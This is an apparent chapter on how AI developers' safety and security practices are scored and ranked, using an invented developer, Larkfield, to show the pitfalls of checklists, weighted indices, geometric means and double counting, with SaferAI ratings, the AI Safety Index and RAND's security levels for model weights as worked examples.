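Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They give the example of a framework that gets an F for credibility and robustness and an A for the other five criteria. If an A is worth 5 and an F is worth 0, the average is about 3.6, which is closer to a B than a C, but the framework wouldn't keep anyone safe even if the company followed it faithfully.

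They suggest that anyone who does want an overall grade could multiply weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. The example would then get zero. The weights in their formula would not affect the ranking, because together they multiply every framework's total by the same number.

### Two developers with 18 items out of 20

A simple count has the same weakness as that average. Suppose an insurer sends a 20-item security checklist to Larkfield and to Penmoor, another invented developer, and each meets 18 items. Neither has rehearsed its plan for telling customers about a break-in. Larkfield also has no record of which employees have completed security training. Penmoor has that record but doesn't limit which employees can read its model weights.

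Both companies score 90%. Larkfield could probably fix its records in a week, but at Penmoor any employee, or anyone who steals an employee's password, could copy the company's most valuable file. In Penmoor's total, its training record makes up for its missing access limits. When a high score on one criterion offsets a low score on another in a total, this is called compensation.

A minimum requirement is a criterion that a company must meet whatever its other scores are. If the insurer only covers developers that limit access to their model weights, Penmoor fails and Larkfield passes. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks work similarly, since good practice elsewhere isn't supposed to excuse missing safeguards.

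The insurer could also organize the whole checklist into maturity levels, for example by putting access limits at level 1 and the training record and the rehearsal at level 3.

| Method | Larkfield | Penmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Access limits as a minimum requirement | Pass | Fail |
| Ladder | Level 2 | Level 0 |

Level 0 is a harsh description of Penmoor, which has only one thing to fix before it reaches level 2. A company with no security at all would also be at level 0. Reporting the count next to the level would show the difference between them.

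The result also depends heavily on which level the insurer puts each item on. If the training record were on level 1, Larkfield would be at level 0 too. The designer of a ladder therefore needs a good reason for the position of every item. Otherwise, the requirements for each level just reflect the designer's preferences.

### Levels based on the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security against theft of the weights. Each level is meant to stop a more capable attacker than the level below.

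| Level | The attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Operations to which those states give top priority |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and AI company staff, to decide which defences belong at each level. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting flaws in out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

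The researchers assigned each defence against a particular method to the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that method. For example, eight of the methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker kinds of attacker but not for states, so the specific defences against them aren't needed below level 4. They then adjusted the levels with the experts, partly so that one failed defence wouldn't expose the weights.

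The defences at the bottom of the scale are ones that almost any technology company has. Level 3 includes ways for employees to use the weights without being able to copy them. Near the top, a company has to consider attackers who can get their own people hired or tamper with equipment before it arrives.

A ladder of security levels suits this problem because a thief needs only one way in. RAND notes that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect a company from the others, so an average across categories would mislead. RAND's list of attack methods includes exploiting less secure copies of sensitive data and suppliers with access to information. Larkfield's test contractor is a supplier that holds such a copy, so if the contractor could stop only amateurs, Larkfield would be at level 1.

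The upper levels rest on weaker evidence than the lower ones. Experts agreed more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do, and many state operations never become public. RAND also assumes some methods are unknown to security experts, so a company could have every defence listed for level 5 and still have its weights stolen.

Even so, outsiders can use the ladder to ask a developer which attackers it could stop today. Answers are hard to find. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and said that nobody had stated this publicly. This is one person's estimate, and an insurer shouldn't treat it as evidence about any particular company.

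The top level still appears to be a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by states. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to bring American AI systems to that level.

A developer can also lose valuable research without losing any weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI models. People could pass on some of this knowledge in a short conversation. The main defence is to divide it up so that few people know all of it. The two highest levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work and travel. Some of the measures could take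 years and need government help.

So a company might be at level 3 for its weights and level 1 for its research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also leave each organisation to decide which knowledge is worth protecting and against whom. The levels describe what it would probably take to stop a given attacker. An insurer or regulator that wants a minimum requirement still has to choose the level.

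### Presence and quality

Larkfield passed the insurer's test because only forty of its employees can read the model weights. It could honestly answer yes to "Does the company limit who can read its model weights?", but the limit doesn't cover its contractor's full copy, which is one of the copies most worth stealing.

The main objection to checklists is that they record whether a practice is present, not whether it is any good. SaferAI's ratings, for example, give credit even for thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can also get credit for promising an outside audit, then hire auditors who know too little or depend on the company for their income.

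Replacing yes or no with a finer scale doesn't necessarily help. SaferAI scores each criterion from 0 to 100%, but the score rises mainly with the detail in the policy, from "limited information" at 25% to "comprehensive detail" at 90%. A company could therefore score well on a badly chosen threshold by describing it thoroughly.

Rewriting the items is more promising. Earlier editions of the transparency index accepted almost any clear description of what a model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues instead asked for a list of the capabilities the developer had specifically trained the model to have. Similarly, if the insurer asked whether access limits cover every full copy of the weights, including those outside the company, Larkfield would fail that item.

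But an assessor can write such an item only after working out what good practice looks like. That's fairly easy for access limits. To write one for thresholds, the assessor would need to know how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous, and developers are still trying to find that out.

Defenders of checklists can reply that outsiders can check whether an item is present, such as a threshold in a policy, and that another assessor can repeat the check. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can point to the passage. Judging whether a threshold is low enough may require test results and internal documents that only the company has.

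The transparency index offers some evidence that the checks are repeatable. Its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 judgements. This slightly overstates their consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. The average company had about 31 points before it replied, and two people who each said yes at random 31% of the time would agree on 57% of the items. The scorers still did much better than that, and Dotan and colleagues don't expect similar agreement between scorers using their maturity scale.

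Both scorers worked from the same report, however, so their agreement doesn't show that the report was complete. For the six companies that hadn't written their own reports, the team also had an AI agent search for information. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8. A different team using the same checklist could easily have collected different evidence and given different scores.

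A "yes" is easier to confirm than a "no", because one document can prove that a disclosure exists, while proving that it doesn't means searching everywhere. But a correct "no" is more informative, because a company without capability thresholds can't have good ones, while the thresholds a company does have may be good or bad. The insurer should therefore let a developer correct any "no" before refusing cover, and spend its limited time with confidential documents on the items where a weak "yes" would be most expensive. For Larkfield, the insurer should read the contractor's security rules before looking for the missing training record.

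## Weighted indices and how their totals are calculated

Once the insurer has scored every item, it may also want a single number for each developer, for example to set premiums. The usual way to get one is a weighted index. The assessor multiplies each criterion's score by a weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a score and each w is its weight. The weights add up to 1 and are unrelated to the weights of an AI model.

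The controls protecting Larkfield's model weights scored 3 out of 5, and those for its public service scored 4. An insurer that worries mostly about theft might give these scores weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. An insurer that mostly covers outages might swap the two weights and get 3.8 for the same controls.

### From a policy to a percentage

SaferAI publishes every score and weight behind its ratings of written safety frameworks, so anyone can follow the calculation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, sort 65 criteria into four groups, which they call dimensions:

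- **risk identification**, or how the company works out what could go wrong
- **risk analysis and evaluation**, or how much risk it accepts and which test results would trigger stronger safeguards
- **risk treatment**, or the safeguards themselves and the monitoring of whether they work
- **risk governance**, or who makes decisions and who checks them

Each group counts for 25% of the total.

Every criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means the policy doesn't mention the practice, 10 means it barely acknowledges it, and 50 means it describes a structured approach with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because, according to Stelling and colleagues, distinguishing no mention from a minimal one takes more precision than grading the middle.

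Vague wording lowers a score. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The company now scores 10% on whether it has a committee that advises management on risk.

Another criterion is whether the company has an executive risk officer with sufficient resources. Anthropic's policy gives final decisions to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic scores 75% on this criterion, and no other company scores more than 25%. Three successive rounds of averaging then combine this score with others to produce the total.

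| Level | Anthropic's score | Weight in the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 1/6 |
| Advisory and challenge | 39% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 25% |
| Total | 34% | |

Having the officer adds about 0.6 percentage points (75 × 1/6 × 0.20 × 0.25) to Anthropic's total. If Anthropic abolished the position, its total would fall from about 34.3% to 33.6%, both of which round to 34%.

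The four groups have equal weights, but the criteria within them don't. A criterion's share of the total is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the levels above it. The two heaviest criteria count for 5% each. They cover whether the company considers the main risks in the research literature and whether it justifies leaving any out. The lightest, a commitment not to interfere with the findings of evaluations, counts for less than 0.2%.

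The total is probably not useful to an insurer worried about stolen model weights, because containment measures, which control access to the weights and the computers that hold them, account for only 4.4% of it. The thresholds for how strong containment must be account for another 1.7%. Amazon has the highest score for containment measures, 74%, but its total is 18%.

Amazon's 74% for containment also reflects a rule that lets companies earn the score in either of two ways, with SaferAI using the higher result. The first combines how precisely a company defines its containment measures (60% of the score) with how well it shows that they are sufficient (40%). The second is the strength of its process for having outsiders verify the measures. Amazon scores 90% for its definitions and 50% for showing sufficiency, which gives 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. It scores 0 for outside verification, so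 SaferAI uses the 74%.

The same rule applies to deployment measures, the safeguards against misuse of a model that people can already use. A company could say very little about its measures and still score well if it promised excellent outside checks. The rule did not affect containment or deployment scores, though, because no company scored more than 25% for outside verification, and those that scored anything did better by describing their measures.

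### SaferAI's results and the peer ceiling

The totals range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. No company reaches 50% in any group.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
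| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, comes third with a framework that SaferAI helped to write.

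These scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update, and Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy. That version scored 50% on the criterion for halting development, which makes up 3.25% of the total. If version 3, with its weaker pledge to pause, scored 10% on that criterion and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose 1.3 points and fall just behind OpenAI. Other changes in version 3 could have raised the score, so this is only a rough guide to how much one policy revision can affect the total.

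Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing text on every criterion. They take the highest score any company got on each criterion and combine these scores with the usual weights. The peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median.

The ceiling can be much higher than the best score any real company gets. For example, SaferAI scores oversight by averaging a company's scores for a board committee that oversees risk and for an oversight body outside the board. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, get 90% for the committee and 0% for the outside body. Anthropic gets 25% for the committee and 75% for the outside body. Anthropic has the best oversight score, 50%, but the ceiling is the average of the top scores on the two criteria, 90% and 75%, or about 83%.

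The same distinction explains why readers may see both 28% and 39% given for risk analysis and evaluation. OpenAI has the highest score of any single company, 28%. Combining the best scores on each criterion gives 39%, which is the peer ceiling as Stelling and colleagues define it. With that figure, the ceilings for the four groups average (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4, or 54%. Using 28% instead would give 51%. An earlier version of the paper has an overall ceiling of 52% and gives Anthropic 35%, so anyone quoting these numbers should check which version they come from.

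The ceiling is probably somewhat too high, because the scores involve judgement and taking the highest of twelve for each criterion tends to select generous ones. SaferAI also can't tell whether a practice that works at one company would work at another. Still, at least one company has already written down each of these commitments, so it's hard for a company with 18% to argue that nobody could do better.

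### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute leaves much more of the weighting to its panel. The Summer 2026 edition of its index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The panel's seven experts read evidence that the institute collected up to 3 June 2026. They gave each company a letter grade for each domain, though not every expert graded every domain.

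The institute sets no weights inside a domain, so when grading governance, one reviewer might give the most weight to a company's published whistleblowing policy and another to what happened to employees who spoke up. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades for each domain. It then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

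The domains have equal weight, but information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If the reviewers weighted every indicator in a domain equally, each existential safety indicator would make up about 4.2% of the total and each information sharing indicator about 1.7%. Nobody outside the panel can tell what weights the reviewers actually used, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

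The table compares the Summer 2026 results with those the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025 as its Winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
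| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) |

Each company gets the highest grade whose minimum score it reaches. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, to below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind's score dropped by 0.07, but it kept its C. The summer report still lists OpenAI with a C+ in its results chapter but with a C in its scorecard. The C matches the grade boundaries.

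Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised Anthropic to B- and xAI to D- and left OpenAI at C+. The headline that no company scored above a C+ therefore depends partly on rounding down.

A change of 0.03 is also too small to attribute to OpenAI. Two of the winter panel's eight members left, and one new expert joined. The institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use. Either the panel changes or the new indicators could easily have moved the average that much.

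OpenAI's total barely changed, but its grades in individual areas changed more. They fell in risk assessment (from B to C+), governance (from C+ to C) and information sharing (from B to B-), and rose in current harms (from C- to C) and existential safety (from D to D+). A business customer who cares about how a company tests its models would want to know about the fall in risk assessment, which can't be seen from the overall grade.

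Readers can't recalculate the overall scores from the published letter grades either. Anthropic's six grades average 2.55, but its overall score is 2.66, apparently because the institute averages the domain scores before rounding them down to letters. Alibaba Cloud's grades match Z.ai's in five domains and are higher in governance, yet its overall score is 0.01 lower.

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told AFP that the index isn't suited to its approach to developing models, according to a report carried by NDTV. Mistral releases open-weight models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" and that the company hadn't answered its survey. The missing survey response may explain why the panel had less evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the index suits Mistral's approach.

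Mistral is right about some indicators. For example, one in the current harms domain covers protections that stop customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer has little control over if anyone can download the model. But an open developer can test for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers just as well as a closed one.

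The objection also wouldn't change Mistral's grade. A C for current harms instead of an F would have raised its total by at most 0.33, to 0.66, which is still an F. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher.

AI Lab Watch, which has not been updated since September 2025, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. The Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' technical safety research, but adds newer work and companies that the list doesn't cover.

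### How much a strong score should make up for a weak one

All these totals are averages, so a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. In SaferAI's ratings, OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on risk identification and on risk analysis and evaluation, but Anthropic still ranks first, with an average of 34.25 against 33.25, largely because of its 14-point lead in governance.

A geometric mean lets high scores compensate less for low ones. For four scores, it is the fourth root of their product. Anthropic's scores multiply to 26 × 21 × 41 × 49 = 1,096,914, and the fourth root is about 32.4. OpenAI's multiply to 32 × 28 × 38 × 35 = 1,191,680, and the fourth root is about 33.0, so OpenAI is now ahead.

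If a company has the same score in every group, its average and geometric mean are equal. If two companies have the same average, the one with more uneven scores will generally have the lower geometric mean. Anthropic would add about 0.4 points to its geometric mean by raising its lowest group score from 21 to 22, but less than 0.2 by raising its highest from 49 to 50. Either change would add 0.25 points to its average.

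Taking the minimum allows no compensation at all. Anthropic's lowest group score is 21 and OpenAI's is 28.

The choice of rule also reverses the order of two other pairs in SaferAI's ratings.

| Company | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33.25 | 33.0 | 28 |
| Microsoft | 18.25 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Amazon | 17.75 | 17.1 | 11 |
| xAI | 16.00 | 13.9 | 5 |
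| NVIDIA | 15.50 | 14.9 | 11 |

xAI and NVIDIA both have a published total of 16%. But xAI scores 0 for containment measures, while NVIDIA scores 30%. To an insurer covering theft, the two frameworks are not equally good.

An average makes sense when different kinds of loss add up. Suppose Larkfield expects to lose $40 million a year to outages and another $40 million to lawsuits. Reducing either loss by $10 million is equally good, so progress on one makes up for a lack of progress on the other.

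The case for a geometric mean is stronger when each step depends on the one before. A company can't set a threshold for a danger it hasn't noticed, and a threshold is useless without a safeguard. If a company notices half of the serious dangers and has working safeguards for half of those, it has dealt with a quarter of the serious dangers, although the average of the two scores is 50%. SaferAI's groups for identification, analysis and treatment seem to follow much the same pattern.

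SaferAI's percentages measure how fully a policy describes a practice, not the share of dangers that the practice catches. A policy that scores 26% for identification might cover nearly all the dangers that matter, or hardly any. The geometric mean sensibly lowers the total when scores are uneven, but the size of the reduction has no particular justification.

A geometric mean is also unusable when any score is zero, because it multiplies the scores together and the whole product becomes zero. All twelve companies score 0 on the criterion for stating their risk tolerance (the most risk they will accept) entirely in numbers, so a geometric mean across all 65 criteria would give every company 0. It is usable only after some ordinary averaging, as with the four groups here.

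Using the lowest component score as the total suits cases where any one weakness is enough to cause the loss, such as the theft of model weights. But a company can then raise its total only by improving its weakest area, and a single scoring mistake can determine the result.

Taking the lowest domain grade as the total can also hide differences between companies. In the AI Safety Index, that grade is a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, a D for Google DeepMind and an F for the other six. Meta and Mistral would both get an F overall, although Meta does at least as well as Mistral in every domain and better in five.

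### Averaging grades

Averaging also assumes that equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in what is being measured. Letter grades and 1-to-5 ratings are ordinal scales, which rank things without measuring how far apart they are. An examiner can be sure that a 4 is better than a 3 without knowing whether the gap is as large as the one between 2 and 3.

Larkfield's size-of-loss scores show how averaging scores can go wrong. The theft of its model weights would cost $2 billion, which scores 5, and a two-day outage would cost $20 million, which scores 3. The average score is 4, which stands for a loss between $100 million and $1 billion. But the average loss is $1.01 billion, which scores 5. The results differ because each step on the scale multiplies the loss by ten, and averaging the scores doesn't account for this.

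The dollar amounts in that example provide a way to check, but there is no such check for the quality of a policy. SaferAI's scale makes the step from 25% to 50% two and a half times as large as the step from 0 to 10%. Someone could reasonably think the step from 0 should be the largest, because admitting a problem exists is the hardest part.

Averaging lets high scores offset low ones, which can change the order of companies. SaferAI scores decision-making on four equally weighted criteria: owners for each risk, a management risk committee, rules for go/no-go decisions, and procedures for escalating incidents. Microsoft scores 75, 0, 75 and 0 on these, in that order, for an average of 37.5%. Amazon scores 25, 10, 75 and 25, for an average of 33.75%, so Microsoft ranks higher despite scoring zero on two criteria.

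If an assessor keeps every judgement the same but numbers the seven levels from 0 to 6, each step counts equally. Microsoft then gets 4, 0, 4 and 0, for a total of 8, and Amazon moves ahead with 2, 1, 4 and 2, for a total of 9. Both sets of numbers are consistent with the written descriptions of the levels, which specify only their order.

Converting the AI Safety Index's letter grades to numbers involves the same kind of choice. On the usual American scale, an F is worth 0 and a D- is worth 0.7, while most other steps between grades add 0.3. A reviewer who raises a company from F to D- therefore adds more than twice as much to its score as one who raises it from D- to D. This matters for the lowest-scoring companies, which have many grades in that range.

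An assessor can avoid the assumption by reporting how many criteria reached each level. For decision-making, Amazon's policy covers all four criteria to some extent, while Microsoft's has substantial detail on two and nothing on the others. This description is longer than a percentage but more useful to someone who has to question the companies. If a single number is unavoidable, the assessor can at least try several sets of numbers for the levels and check whether the companies' ranking changes.

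### Where weights come from

There is no standard method for choosing weights. Stelling and colleagues weight each criterion by their own judgement of its importance to effective risk management. The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers set the weights within each domain. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives every indicator one point.

When groups are weighted equally, a topic's share of the total depends on how many groups the designer divides it into. If SaferAI split governance into two groups, one for decisions and one for oversight, and gave all five groups equal weight, governance would carry 40% of the total instead of 25%. If each company's two new groups scored the same as its old governance group, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would grow from 1.0 to 3.6 points with no change to either company's policy.

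An insurer can instead set index weights according to the losses it might have to pay for. Without controls, Larkfield faces a $2 billion theft of its model weights about once every ten years, or $200 million a year on average. If it also had two outages a year at $20 million each, those would add $40 million a year. Index weights proportional to these losses would be about 0.83 for the model weights and 0.17 for the public service, close to the 0.8 and 0.2 the insurer might have picked by instinct.

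This ties the weights to something the insurer cares about. But the figures for theft are guesses, and if a theft were expected only once every fifty years, the two weights would be equal. A regulator would need different weights because it would count losses to other people. Under any method, a criterion's stated weight can differ from its actual influence on the total, for example when several criteria rise and fall together.

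### Testing a ranking

Nobody can prove that a set of weights is right, so it makes sense to vary them and see how the results change. A simple test of SaferAI's ratings gives each of the four groups in turn 40% of the total and the other three 20% each. The table shows every company's rank under the original weights and these four alternatives.

| Company | Equal weights | More identification | More analysis | More treatment | More governance |
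|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Amazon | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| xAI | 8 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Magic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

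Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places under every set of weights, but which one is first depends on the weights. G42 is always third and Cohere is always last. The middle ranks are much less stable, with Microsoft ranging from fifth to eighth and xAI from sixth to ninth, so a sixth-place rank mostly reflects the choice of weights.

Another useful check is to find the weight at which two companies change places. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total, with the other groups sharing the rest equally, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. Few people could justify weighting governance at 25% rather than 19%. For G42 to overtake OpenAI, governance would have to count for more than 81%, a weight hardly anyone would defend.

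Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. OpenAI scores higher than Meta in all four groups, so no choice of group weights can put Meta ahead. OpenAI also leads every other company in the table in all four groups, except Anthropic and G42. These are the safest conclusions to draw from the index, as long as the group scores are right.

Those scores also involve judgement, so an assessor should vary them too. Anthropic gets 50% on one of the two most heavily weighted criteria, which is whether a framework covers the main risks in the research literature. If a stricter scorer gave it 25%, the next level down, its total would fall by 1.25 points and OpenAI would lead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about such scores. An insurer should therefore treat Anthropic and OpenAI as tied on this index and shouldn't offer either a lower premium because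 of a one-point lead.

The top of the AI Safety Index ranking is less sensitive to weights. Anthropic's published grades match or beat OpenAI's in all six domains, so Anthropic would stay ahead under any ordinary weights. Both have a C+ in risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute says OpenAI leads there, so OpenAI could come first if that domain had nearly all the weight.

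## Double counting

Suppose an insurer scores developers on ten equally weighted criteria. Three cover whether access limits apply to every full copy of the model weights, whether every outside holder of the weights follows the developer's own security rules, and whether the developer could delete all copies within a day. Larkfield, one of the developers, fails all three because its test contractor has a copy. If Larkfield took the copy back, its score would rise by 30 points out of 100.

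Double counting occurs when one fact affects the total score through two or more criteria without the designer intending it. For example, if one contractor's copy affects three criteria that each have a weight of 10%, it counts for 30% of the total, which the insurer probably never decided it should.

The insurer might have a good reason to let the copy count for 30%, for example if its policies mostly cover theft. It could then write a single criterion with a weight of 30%. Larkfield's total would be the same, but readers could see the weight and object to it.

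Measuring something several times isn't double counting either, as long as the measurements share one weight. If three people score Larkfield's access limits and the insurer averages their scores, the criterion still counts for 10%, and the typical error falls by about 42%, assuming the scorers' errors are unrelated and equally large.

### Four forms

| Form | Two criteria that overlap at Larkfield |
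|---|---|
| The same fact under two criteria | Access limits on every copy, and security rules for outside holders |
| A cause beside its consequence | The lack of a second cloud provider, and the length of last year's outages |
| A control beside the lower risk it produces | Encryption of the weights, and the likelihood of theft with encryption in place |
| One index as an input to another | An outside rating of the written policy, and an overall index that already includes that rating |

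An assessor should count a consequence separately from its cause when it reveals a weakness that isn't already in the score. If Larkfield's cloud provider fails and the chat service is down for two days, the lack of a second provider, which is already in the score, explains the outage. If the service stays down for a third day because nobody knows how to restart it, the assessor should count that as a new weakness.

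Counting a control twice can make a developer look much safer than it is. Larkfield's controls cut its expected yearly loss from theft by 80%, from $200 million to $40 million. An assessor who starts from the $40 million and takes off another 80% for the same controls gets $8 million, a fifth of the correct figure.

### Overlaps in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index contains several overlaps. Their size is uncertain because reviewers choose their own weights within each domain and can adjust for any overlap they notice. The percentages here assume that all indicators in a domain count equally.

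The Future of Life Institute scores safety frameworks as their own domain, which makes up 16.7% of the total. Its information sharing domain has ten indicators, one of which covers the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks. That indicator makes up another 1.7% of the total. Publishing a framework can therefore raise a company's score in both domains.

A company can also get credit twice just for signing a commitment. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but has not published a framework. In the grading sheets for the framework domain, the institute fills Mistral's column with text from the commitments and notes that the text is only for reference. But according to the results chapter, companies without a framework got a higher score for signing such commitments. Mistral could therefore get credit in two domains for promising a document it hasn't published.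 The credit can't have been large, since Mistral still got an F for frameworks.

The framework also matters elsewhere in the index. For most companies that have one, the grading sheets on dangerous capabilities list the decision the company reached under it. The score for whistleblowing policies includes an item on protecting staff who report violations of the framework. Neither is the same as having a framework, but a company without one will find it hard to do well on either.

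The institute also counts completing its survey as an indicator of information sharing, and it uses the answers as evidence in other domains. For example, Google has not published its whistleblowing policy but described it in the survey. The institute scored the policy 5.6 out of 10, about the same as the published policies of Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4). The institute gives 0 points where it has no information, so Google's score would probably have been much lower without the survey. Responding to the survey could therefore raise Google's scores in both information sharing and governance.

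This overlap is only partial, because responding to a survey is separate from having a good policy. Z.ai returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions, and scored 0 for the quality of its policy.

Four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of model tests: Stanford's HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, and a collection from the Center for AI Safety. HELM Safety and TrustLLM include tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's collection includes attacks on AI agents. A model that is easy to manipulate could lose points on all three.

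The tests still measure some different things. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that break rules drawn from regulations and company policies, while the Center for AI Safety also tests whether a model lies under pressure. Z.ai's model had the best average on AIR-Bench, but on HELM Safety it beat only the models from DeepSeek and Mistral.

The institute also uses SaferAI's criteria and draws on its evidence for the framework domain, but the institute's own reviewers do the grading. This is a milder form of double counting than copying SaferAI's scores into the total. However, if SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's policy, the reviewers could easily miss it too. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between assessors who gathered their evidence separately.

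An insurer that averaged the two ratings would also, perhaps without noticing, give written frameworks about 58% of the weight, because they make up all of SaferAI's rating and a sixth of the AI Safety Index.

### Weight and influence

A criterion's weight determines how many points a company gains by improving on it. The criterion's effect on the ranking also depends on how much companies' scores on it vary and how those scores correlate with scores on other criteria.

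*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures a criterion's influence on total scores by the share of the variation in totals that the criterion alone can predict. When the relationship is linear, this share is the squared correlation between the criterion and the total.

Suppose an index has three equally weighted criteria whose scores all have a variance of 1, so that they are equally spread out. The first is unrelated to the other two, which have a correlation of ρ with each other. The squared correlations with the total are then:

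first criterion: 1 / (3 + 2ρ)

each of the other two: (1 + ρ)² / (3 + 2ρ)

If ρ is 0, each criterion has a squared correlation of one third. If ρ is 0.9, the first criterion has a squared correlation of 1 / 4.8, or about 0.21, and each of the others has 3.61 / 4.8, or about 0.75. These three figures add up to more than 1 because the related criteria predict much of the same variation.

Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who puts equal weight on publications, teaching and administrative work. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, teaching has almost three times as much influence as publications. A researcher could fairly complain that all three were supposed to be equally important.

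Double counting also happens in published rankings. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, recruiters' opinions had a weight of 10% and the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20%. Yet Paruolo and colleagues found that recruiters' opinions could predict about 54% of the variation in total scores, and the teacher ratio only about 20%. This is probably because recruiters tend to admire the same universities as academics, whose opinions had a weight of 40%.

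A criterion can also have a weight without affecting the ranking. Every company scores 0 on SaferAI's criterion for stating risk tolerance entirely in numbers, so the criterion only lowers their totals.

SaferAI's four equally weighted groups of criteria also differ in influence. These squared correlations come from the rounded group scores of the twelve companies:

| Group | Lowest and highest score | Squared correlation with the total |
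|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% to 32% | 0.67 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% to 28% | 0.60 |
| Risk treatment | 5% to 41% | 0.79 |
| Risk governance | 7% to 49% | 0.70 |

Identification and analysis have a correlation of 0.91, which on its own would give them extra influence. They still have the least influence of the four because companies' scores on them vary less. Someone who looked only at correlations would wrongly conclude that these two dominate.

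### What a correlation can show

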